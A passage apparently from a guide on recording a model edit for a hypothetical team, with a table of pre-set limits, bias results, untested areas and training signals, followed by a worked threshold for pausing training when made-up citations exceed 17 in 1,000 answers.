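| Limits set beforehand | Made-up citations 1%, missing caveats 25%, with the date and the person who approved them |
| Results | Bias strength and margin of error for all 12 attributes, before and after the edit, including those with no effect |
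| Not tested | Conversations of more than one turn, languages other than English, hidden triggers |
| Decision | Use the edited model if the pilot stays within the limits, otherwise reject it |
| Signals during training | Citations checked in 1,000 answers at every checkpoint, stated confidence, answer length, accuracy on medicine questions |

The attributes with no effect belong in the record because otherwise a later reader can't tell whether they were tested. The margin of error belongs there too, because a result of "no effect, ±0.05" is still consistent with a bonus that would more than double an attribute's odds at this $\beta$.

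Each signal needs a threshold for action and a person responsible for acting on it. If 1% of answers contained made-up citations, a sample of 1,000 would include about 10 such answers on average, and 17 or more less than 3% of the time. The hypothetical team could therefore pause training if it finds 17 or more. It should also list the changes that would make the record out of date, such as a new starting policy, a smaller $\beta$ or a new type of prompt.
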